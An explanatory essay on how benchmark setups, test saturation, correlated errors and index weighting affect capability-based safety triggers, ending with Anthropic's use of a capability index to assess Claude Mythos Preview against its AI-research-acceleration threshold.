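A model's score on a single test can vary widely with the setup. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one setup and 70.3% with another.

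The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affects scores so much. With the official harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost its oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later measured a larger gap with GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives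 scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

The test setup can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard harness, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's main results table, Astra leads with 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%.

Suppose a developer had promised to change its safety strategy once any model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The trigger would have fired in September 2026 if scores came from the adapted harness, but would not have fired by early December if they came from the standard one. The standard harness allows fairer comparisons between companies, but a trigger meant to detect danger should use the higher score, because anyone who puts a model to serious use will give it the best software available.

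The two setups are also easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% behind OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" came from the adapted harness. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra's score was 62.7% two months later, which is still a very large rise.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

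METR's time horizon became less informative in 2026 for a different reason. METR models the chance that an AI succeeds at a task that takes people a time t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. The best models had begun to complete some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate where their success rate falls.

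METR (2026) calculates the uncertainty by drawing a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and fitting the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. If the model fails only a few long tasks, some samples will leave out most of those tasks, and h will be very large in those samples.

In January 2026 one of the original study's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) had estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Such intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they were widening as the test neared saturation. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI gives a range from 5 to 66 hours. A trigger set at a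 week of skilled work, or 40 hours, would fall inside that range, so nobody could have told from the estimate whether the model had reached it.

There were few relevant tasks from the start. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about AGI and competition with China from just 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated time horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve.

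Changes to a test can also be mistaken for changes in AI. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the revised figures that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, whereas METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months is equivalent to a little over threefold a year. The tenfold figure covers only recent years, so part of the difference reflects a real acceleration, but a trigger based on the growth rate could have fired partly because METR had changed its tasks. In March METR also corrected its fitting program, which had mistakenly been adding a penalty to the calculation.

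The METR researcher still defends the long-run trend, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and even a large error in one model's time horizon barely changes the slope over several years. The measure is therefore better suited to a trigger based on the long-run rate of progress than to one based on a single model's level. But it may be poor at detecting a recent acceleration. The human completion times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in them could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

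### How much averaging can remove

If one test overstates a model's ability and another understates it, the average of the two will be closer to the truth than at least one of them. Averaging helps more when the tests' errors are more independent.

Suppose there are n measures on the same scale. Each has an error with variance σ², which is the average squared size of the error, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The covariance of two errors, which measures how far they move together, is then ρσ². The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so its variance is

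nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this quantity divided by n²:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. The typical error is the square root of the variance. With 40 measures and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance is σ²/40, so the typical error is 16% of a single measure's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.3175σ² and the typical error is 56% of a single measure's.

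| Correlation of errors | 5 measures | 10 measures | 40 measures | Unlimited measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 44% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 61% | 56% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 80% | 78% | 77% |

If the errors of 40 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average is about as accurate as the average of three independent benchmarks. Ten dissimilar benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 give a more accurate average than those 40. An organisation that wants a more reliable trigger should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before it adds more benchmarks similar to those it already has, such as another mathematics exam.

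The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, which nobody can observe directly. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, but much of that is because a better model does better on most tests, which is what an index should capture. A shared error can also make all the scores rise together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the models improved or some common influence raised every result. Someone who assumed independent errors when the true correlation was 0.3 would calculate an interval for the average of 40 tests that was about three and a half times too narrow.

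Even so, combining tests can give a much more precise estimate than a single test that is close to its limit. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 146.6 to 152.6. Five points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so this interval covers a factor of about 2.3 in time horizon. A 95% interval would cover a factor of about 2.7, while METR's 95% interval for the same model covers a factor of 11.

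The comparison somewhat favors the ECI because Opus 4.5 scores almost the same as GPT-5, one of the index's two fixed points, and scores close to a fixed point are easier to estimate.

### Errors that benchmarks share

Four causes can push many AI benchmarks in the same direction: contamination, the test setup, the inference budget and optimisation for benchmarks.

**Contamination** happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should have to work out. Companies collect much of the same text from the internet, so one leak can raise many models' scores. The usual defence is to keep questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports record scores only on tasks it keeps fully or partly private. Contamination could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% officially,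 though the official games may simply be harder.

**The test setup** affects scores on any benchmark that requires a long series of actions, not only ARC-AGI-3, because the harness determines what the model can remember. In a plain average of 40 tests, a better harness that adds 30 points to one test raises the average by only 0.75 points. If testers adopt better harnesses for ten tests at once and each score rises by 30 points, the average rises by 7.5 points without any change in the models. The scores that Ho and colleagues took from outside sources generally came from different setups for different models, which makes the errors less uniform but harder to correct.

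**The inference budget** is the computing power a model may use while working on an answer. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum, according to ARC Prize. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, so more reasoning did not always help. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Epoch AI uses each model's best result, which avoids an arbitrary choice of setting. But if companies and testers spend more on each answer every year, the extra spending will appear in the index as progress.

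Optimisation for benchmarks may be the hardest cause to remove. METR's researcher points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train models, and companies train heavily on such tasks. A benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating how well models do real work, which is difficult. This bias affects nearly every automatically graded test, so adding more of them will not average it away.

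Benchmarks can also all miss the same weakness. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Yet most user feedback on Astra was negative, because it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Adding many more problems with clear answers would probably not have revealed this weakness.

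The harm done by an error that the measures share depends on the kind of trigger. An error that adds five points to every model's score makes a trigger based on the level of the score fire too early. It doesn't affect a trigger based on the rate of increase, because the five points cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. An error that grows over time, such as one caused by a rising inference budget, looks the same as faster progress and can set off either kind of trigger.

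### Tests of an acceleration alarm

Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a composite index could serve as a rate trigger. They simulated histories of AI progress in which model capability rose along a straight line until a date they chose, then along a steeper one, while benchmarks became harder at a steady pace. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these histories and gave their method only the scores.

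The method estimated each model's capability from the scores and fitted two straight lines to the leading models, as Epoch AI has done with the public index. It counted an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It detected accelerations of four or eight times only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect, and raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The method was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. This is relevant to the concern about AI automating its own research, since the speed-up might begin inside one company and affect only a few of the models in a public index.

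The method was much less reliable at ruling out acceleration. In histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. The researchers therefore recommend using it with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

An alarm with such a high error rate can still be useful. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled, and suppose the method detects 90% of real doublings (an illustrative figure). The table shows how that 10% probability would change.

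| False alarm rate | Probability of a doubling after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1% |
| 38% | 21% | 2% |
| 54% | 16% | 2% |

At the average false alarm rate, an alarm only doubles the probability, while the absence of an alarm cuts it to about a fifth. An organisation that considers a missed pivot nine times as bad as a needless one has a threshold of 10%, so it should act on an alarm even in the table's worst case. An organisation that considers the two errors equally bad should not act on the alarm alone, even in the best case.

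Waiting for a second alarm the following month would not help much, because the two readings would share almost all of their data. If they were independent, the chance that both were false would be 0.38², or about 14%, but the overlap would make it higher. Confirmation from a different kind of measure, such as a trial of how much AI speeds up researchers, would help more.

The simulations also favoured the method because they used a sudden break between two straight lines, which is the pattern it tests for. If AI gradually takes over more of the research, the slope will rise gradually too, and the change could take longer to detect.

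### The speed-up of 2024

When the researchers applied the same method to real scores, it placed a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year on their scale before the break and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen, so a rule based on that threshold would not have triggered, even though the shortfall was well within the uncertainty.

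Other estimates also find that progress accelerated in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90% on the ECI and at 40% on METR's time horizon, where it dates the change to October. Ho and colleagues get 75% for the time horizon by comparing the doubling times of seven and four months in METR's original study. A trigger set at 1.5 times the earlier rate would have fired on three of these four estimates, and one set at 2 times would have fired on none. Combining the measures makes it more certain that progress sped up, but does not show whether the speed-up passed a strict threshold.

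All of these estimates were also made with hindsight. The real-data test by Ho and colleagues used results from as late as 2025, long after the break, so it does not show what the method would have reported in the summer of 2024. They did find that a straight line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They attribute this to reasoning models, the first of which came out that month, but their method dates the break several months earlier, so a strategist who trusted that date would have looked for a cause in the wrong months.

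### Recession signals from 2022 to 2024

Economists have far more experience than AI researchers with composite and single-measure alarms. Three well-known signals of a US recession gave false alarms between 2022 and 2024.

The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes the Leading Economic Index every month. The index combines ten measures, including factory orders, building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment benefits. The yield curve compares the interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates are usually higher. When they fall below short-term rates, investors probably expect the central bank to cut rates, often because they expect the economy to weaken. The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, uses only the unemployment rate.

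| Signal | Threshold | When it signalled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Economic Index | The index falls at an annual rate of more than about 4% over six months, and more of its components weaken than strengthen | From the summer of 2022; the Conference Board withdrew the warning in February 2024 | No recession |
| Yield curve | The ten-year interest rate falls below the two-year rate | Briefly in spring 2022, then from July 2022 to September 2024 | No recession |
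| Sahm rule | The three-month average of unemployment is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous year | August 2024, when the gap reached 0.53 points | No recession |

The US economy grew by more than 2% in both 2023 and 2024, so the composite gave a false alarm that lasted about a year and a half. This happened despite its ten components, partly because they shared causes of error. Four of them track manufacturing, which weakened after the pandemic as households moved their spending from goods back to services, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

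The composite and the yield curve were not independent either. One of the index's ten components is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which turned negative in late 2022 and then helped keep the index falling. The central bank had raised short-term rates quickly to fight inflation, and investors could expect it to cut them once inflation fell, with or without a recession. A rule requiring any two of the three signals would have given a false alarm in 2022. A rule requiring all three would not have fired when the Sahm rule did in August 2024, because the Leading Economic Index had by then stopped signalling a recession.

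The single-measure Sahm rule was easier to interpret when it went wrong. Unemployment can rise because employers dismiss people or because more people start looking for work. Sahm said she did not think the economy was in recession, and pointed to the growing number of workers, partly from immigration. She had proposed the rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. If Congress had adopted it, the government would have started sending money during an expansion, and stopping the payments on the basis of her explanation would have required overriding the rule.

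This episode cannot show whether composites are generally better or worse than single measures. It covers one unusual period, and the signals have different purposes. The Leading Economic Index and the yield curve are meant to warn of a recession months ahead, while the Sahm rule is meant to detect one that has already begun. Because no recession occurred, the episode also provides no evidence about whether the signals miss recessions. Some version of the yield curve had inverted before each of the eight US recessions since the late 1960s, so someone who ignored it after 2024 because of one false alarm could easily miss the next recession.

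The comparison with recession signals gives a reason to be modest about AI triggers. Economists could choose their thresholds by studying many past recessions, and a recognised committee decides when each one began and ended, yet all three signals still failed within about two years. AI researchers have no such committee to decide whether progress has accelerated dramatically. A threshold set at a doubling can be tested on only one well-documented speed-up, and whether that speed-up crossed the threshold depends on how the analyst divides the data.

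## How weights, scales and components move the trigger

Building an index means choosing which tests to include, how to put the scores on a common scale and how to combine them. Each choice affects how much a gain in one ability counts relative to a gain in another, and therefore when a trigger fires.

Statisticians know this problem well from indices that compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is their standard guide. It advises index makers to start from a theory of what the index should measure, select indicators that fit it, normalise them (convert them to common units), weight them and combine them. They should then repeat the calculation with other defensible choices to see how much the result changes.

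Even normalisation can reverse a ranking. A common method converts the lowest score in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose models' scores range from 40 to 90 on a coding test and from 60 to 70 on a biology test.

| | Coding | Biology | Average of raw scores | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 | 71 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 68 | 0.60 |

Model A leads on the raw scores and model B leads on the rescaled ones, because rescaling makes each biology point count as much as five coding points. If another company releases a model that scores 80 in biology, the biology range doubles and both A and B fall to 0.45. A trigger set at 0.55 would have fired for model B before that release but not after it, although B had not changed.

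### What one ability is worth in terms of another

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion criticised what he called "mashup" indices, whose makers choose the components and weights with little guidance from theory. His main complaint was that the makers seldom state the trade-offs their formula implies. The weights determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, much as market prices determine how many haircuts equal a car in gross domestic product.

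The UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, shows how changing the formula can alter those rates. In 2010 the UN replaced an arithmetic mean of the three parts with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one part would make up less for a low score on another. Ravallion pointed out in a separate paper that this greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries. A poor country's index could rise with only a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed.

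The same choice arises for AI. The arithmetic mean adds n scores and divides by n, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. Here are two systems tested on three abilities, with the highest and lowest scores as further ways to summarise them:

| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
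| Even system | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The uneven system scores higher than the even one on the arithmetic mean but much lower on the geometric mean. A trigger set at 0.5 would fire for both systems with the arithmetic mean but only for the even one with the geometric mean. Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. If the third ability counted for 40% of the arithmetic mean instead of one third, the uneven system would score 0.58 and fall behind the even one.

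The best rule for combining scores depends on the danger. When any one ability could do great harm, as with hacking or biology, the highest score matters most. The lowest score deserves more weight when the danger is an AI replacing a research team, if that requires it to write code, run experiments and choose research questions. Even then, people could choose the questions while the AI did the rest, and research might speed up a great deal before the lowest score rose.

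### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built an index that expresses closeness to AGI as a percentage. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The index covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

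| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The researchers chose equal weights to reward breadth, but equal weights also let a gain in one ability offset an equal loss in another. If a successor to GPT-5 lost all its on-the-spot reasoning and got full marks for speed, its total would still be 57. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the index draws its authority from a theory psychologists developed without AI in mind, but that the tests for machines, the weights and the pass mark are later choices that the makers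 of the index need to disclose.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding the scores lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential. He recalculates them with the generalised mean,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n]^(1/p),

where the s values are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean is the case p = 1. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores harder still. Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

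Fourati uses a total score of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure in the table. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, its harmonic mean rounds to 0%, and its score on Fourati's averaged measure is 24%. GPT-4 has a total of 27%, geometric and harmonic means of 0%, and an averaged score of 7%. A trigger set at "halfway to AGI" would therefore have fired for GPT-5 under the original rule, but GPT-5 would have been far below the threshold under Fourati's.

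The lower figures depend on the value used in place of zero scores. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% with a floor of 1% and about 8% with a floor of one billionth, although no memory test could distinguish between these floors.

A strict mean can also jump. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean is about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5. A developer could therefore set off a trigger based on the geometric mean just by adding a modest memory feature. That would be a false alarm unless memory were the last obstacle to replacing human workers.

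Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, since the test's makers could have produced almost any score by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

A trigger set at full AGI would not depend on the choice of mean, because whichever mean is used, a system scores 100% if and only if it reaches 100% in all ten abilities. Anyone who wants earlier warning has to set the trigger lower, where the choice matters most.

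*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a geometric mean to combine ten components, including autonomy, planning, economic output and control of physical machines. With equal weights, a system that scored 1 on nine components and 0.01 on physical control would get 0.63 overall. Such a system could already be doing all of an AI company's research, though 0.63 might be a reasonable score on an index of general autonomy.

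### The weights nobody chose

The ECI has no list of weights because a program fits the whole scale to the scores, but it still weights benchmarks implicitly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. A field with many separate benchmarks, such as mathematics, therefore counts for more than a field with one.

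The formula also gives some benchmarks more influence than others. In the original version, which minimises squared errors, a benchmark's pull on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to

α² × s² × (1 − s)²,

where α is the benchmark's slope and s is the model's expected score. A benchmark on which the model scores 50% has about 28 times the pull of an equally steep one on which it scores 95%. Slope matters as well: at the same score, ARC-AGI would have about seven times the pull of WeirdML, because its scores rise 2.7 times as steeply. As models improve, the weight moves from the tests they have mastered to newer ones. A comparison of this year's best model with one from two years ago is thus partly a comparison between different mixtures of skills.

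A general index can also fail to flag a dangerous specialised model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's own warning that a model specialised in a narrow field may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in that field. A model built to design proteins might never come near an ECI trigger, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

The choice of benchmarks could also matter because companies may train their models to do well on the tests they advertise. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks whose results leading companies publish with recent benchmarks whose results they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, or about 3 points on the public scale. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap may be due to chance. But 3 points is more than two months of progress at the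 recent pace, enough to affect a trigger that is close to firing.

### More than one dimension

Some of these difficulties arise because capability is not a single quantity. Ho and colleagues describe an Epoch AI analysis in which two patterns explained most of the variation in models' scores. The first was roughly what the ECI measures. The second was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which the analyst named "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

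Two models with the same ECI score can therefore pose different risks. Writing code is a large part of AI research, so the model with more Claudiness may speed up that research more.

Researchers disagree on how many dimensions AI capability has. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study found a single general factor and another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to changes in which AI systems researchers test. If so, the dimensions may shift as new kinds of model appear, and weights chosen this year may not suit next year's models.

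A four-part version of the ECI from 2026, which includes human test-takers, has separate scales for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. Most people solve visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can represent both patterns, and the four-part index predicted scores that its makers had held back much better than a one-scale version did.

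But scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of dimensions. To get a stable answer, the makers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a company's series probably improves on the one before, by more if the gap between releases is longer. The data can override the second assumption, but where data are scarce, some of the measured progress comes from the assumption itself, which is a serious drawback for a rate trigger.

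Models had already passed every group of people, including committees of experts, on the scale for scientific knowledge, but not on the one for fluid intelligence. The makers think the scientific knowledge result reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. A strategist who wants a trigger at "the level of a human expert" therefore has to pick one scale, require several, or weight them, which brings back the problem that the single index had.

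### Trying the same conclusion on another index

One way to find out how much a conclusion owes to an index is to repeat the analysis with a different one. Gringras and Salahshoor did this in an audit of 18,574 academic papers that test language models. They wanted to know how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time, and they had three main results in ECI points:

- The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier.
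- This gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.
- Where a stronger model from the same family was already available, and the two had come out within 90 days of each other, the tested model was a median of 12.63 points behind it.

They then replaced the ECI with two alternatives: ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The first two gaps stayed positive on both. The third was positive on Chatbot Arena, but its median was zero on the Artificial Analysis index. The audit could not determine whether the paired models had equal scores on that index or lacked separate scores.

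The third result was fragile for another reason, its dependence on a single release date. Of the 4,014 papers behind it, 2,588 involved the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were exactly 90 days apart in the data. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which removes the pair and lowers the median from 12.63 to 8.54 points. Before adopting a trigger, an organisation could check whether a second index would have set it off at about the same time and whether the result depends on a single model or date.

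### Whether the steps are equal

A second index can expose a bad choice of components, but both indices may lack equal intervals. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has them. The Celsius scale has equal intervals because going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. By contrast, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but the scores do not show how much better. Without equal intervals, it makes no sense to say that capability is rising steadily or speeding up.

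Epoch AI holds that equal gains on the ECI should be equally impressive. Lewis replies that the formula makes them equal by assumption. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% as two, because Epoch AI chose an S-curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, since changing it for every benchmark would probably leave the overall picture much the same.

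He worries more about the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. If the shapes can differ, the scores still show which model is better, but no longer by how much. By the method's estimate, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data on early models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable.

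Suppose three record-setting models are released a year apart, each scoring 10 ECI points above the last. Five ECI points once corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 10 points is about a quadrupling. The last column divides the second year's gain by the first year's.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 100 | 110 | 120 | 1 |
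| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Score on one benchmark (difficulty 100, slope 0.2) | 50% | 88% | 98% | 0.3 |

The same three models show steady progress, a fourfold acceleration or a sharp slowdown, depending on the measure. A trigger set to fire when the pace doubles would fire only on the second measure. People usually plot time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, which brings the ratio back to 1, but using that scale is also a choice. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. Measured in minutes, that one upgrade added more than all earlier progress combined.

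This objection does not apply to a level trigger. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the models, so a trigger that fires when a model outperforms GPT-5 fires for the same model on all three measures. Rescaling does not change lags measured in time either. If a Chinese model matches what an American model achieved five months earlier, the lag is five months whatever the scale.

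The developers' thresholds for automated research have the same problem. Anthropic's refers to two years' progress in one year, and OpenAI's to a fivefold acceleration. Both require comparing a gain made at a high level of capability with gains made at a lower one, which Lewis thinks nobody can do. The thresholds could still be useful as conventions if the company names the scale in advance.

In the comments on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader believes that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with the essay. Another is confident that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. Even if so, a rate trigger would still be unreliable, because the table shows that changing the units alone can make it fire.

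### Did the tests change, or the models?

Lewis also offers a possible explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's fit, he found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without the method's mild penalty on extreme values. If testers began to measure the skills the new models were best at, the index could have risen faster without a general acceleration.

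He thinks METR's time horizon may have the same flaw. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while its longer ones require many steps to go right in sequence, so a small improvement in reliability at each step produces a large rise in success on the longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones. The two measures would then agree because they share an error, and their agreement would not count as independent confirmation.

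Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be sharper, in which case the method correctly accounts for it. Older or very hard tests may only look less sharp because most models score near the bottom or the top of them.

One argument for the index is that its upward trend doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues ran a test 100 times, each time dropping benchmarks at random, refitting the index and measuring the frontier's average yearly gain. The median gain was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

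This addresses the concern about weights better than the concern about intervals. Each random selection still contains the same mix of older and newer tests and uses the same S-curve, so an error they share would appear in every repetition. The exercise also tested the average slope over the whole period, whereas a rate trigger depends on the ratio between two slopes. The range it found is wide for that purpose. Taking the earlier slope from the lowest result and the later slope from the highest would give a ratio of about 1.5 even with no acceleration. A trigger set at 1.5 would therefore need the same benchmarks in both periods.

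A more direct test would measure progress before and after 2024 using only benchmarks that were informative throughout, or fit older and newer benchmarks separately. Lewis did not refit the index this way because he expected the scarcer data to blur any change in the trend, whether or not it was real. Until someone runs that test well, the 2024 episode is weaker evidence that a composite can detect an acceleration than the agreement between measures suggests.

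Critics draw different practical lessons. An earlier essay, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into a single number. Lewis thinks economic measures such as unemployment are the least bad summary, because people know why a doubling would matter, but he admits they lag behind the technology.

An organisation that still wants a rate trigger can apply the handbook's last step and write the alternative calculations into the rule. It could calculate the slope ratio in six ways, combining each of two curve shapes with each of three benchmark sets. It might pivot if the ratio exceeds 2 in all six, and investigate if it exceeds 2 in only some. This would stop anyone from triggering or preventing the pivot by choosing a convenient version afterwards.

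## How a capability index was used to judge Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used a capability index for the first time to help decide whether a model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed its danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One version of the calculation showed progress at a little under twice its earlier pace, and another showed it at more than four times.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, gives two ways to cross the threshold. AI could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a stronger one sooner, and it wants the threshold to detect such a loop early.

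Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Anterola and colleagues quote an illustration from Anthropic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit of it, a ninefold gain overall. Making two years' progress in one year would then require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because computing power also limits research and each further improvement tends to be harder to find.

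The acceleration also has to come from AI. A company can speed up by hiring people or buying chips, so Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress as a screening test. If the pace has not risen, Anthropic is reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating progress, but a rise requires further investigation to find the cause.

### Why the task tests no longer helped

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks that a model would probably need to complete before it could speed up research much, so a model that failed them was clearly below the threshold. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of them, as the models just before it had. One task was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview passed two of the three marks that Anthropic had set at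 40 hours and missed the one for writing a compiler, where it scored 77.2% and needed 90%.

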